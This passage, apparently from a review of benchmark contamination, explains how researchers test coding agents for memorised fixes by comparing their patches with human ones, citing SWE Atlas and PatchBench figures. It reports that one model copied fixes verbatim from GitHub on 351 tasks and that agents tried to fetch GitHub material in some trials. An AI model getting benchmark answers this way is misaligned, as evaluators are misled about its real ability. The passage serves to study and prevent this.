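Researchers can also look for memorisation by leaving the repository unchanged and examining what the agent writes. If a model has stored the human fix, its patch (the set of lines it adds and removes) may match that fix closely. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) used this method in *SWE Atlas* on tasks that ask agents to reorganise existing code or write new tests. For each successful patch, they calculated the Jaccard similarity to the human one, this time from shared added lines instead of shared word parts.

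On the reorganisation tasks, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On the test-writing tasks, it was between 0.08 and 0.11 for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the agents were not copying the human solutions word for word, but add that this doesn't rule out memorisation.

The similarity figures for reorganised code understate how much the patches overlap. Suppose the human patch and the agent's patch each add three lines and have two in common. That makes four distinct lines, so the similarity is 0.5, although two-thirds of each patch matches the other. Some overlap is normal in these tasks because the agent moves existing code and often has to follow a prescribed interface. An average can also hide a few exact copies among many original solutions. Without a comparison with tasks the model can't have seen, it is hard to say what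 level of similarity would be suspicious.

*PatchBench* (2026) includes such a comparison for security repairs. It used judgements of whether pairs of patches were similar to set a threshold for an automatic similarity measure. On an older benchmark, SEC-bench, three agents exceeded the threshold on 22.0% to 27.7% of their patches. On the new tasks, agents using the same families of models exceeded it on 0% to 1.4%. This gap is much stronger evidence of copying than a single average, but it could partly reflect a difference in difficulty. About 40% of the patches for the new tasks changed entirely different places from the human fix, so they could not have matched it.

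An agent with internet access can look up the answer, so even an exact copy may not come from memory. While revising their benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. After they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues found that agents had tried to fetch material from GitHub in 4 of 210 trials, all of which failed. Tests on renamed repositories also need to block GitHub, because an agent that recognises the project could download the version with its original names.

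Comparing patches also misses cases where memory helps an agent find the fault but doesn't show in the fix. In the Django example, the patch was the same with both sets of names, and only the work leading to it differed.
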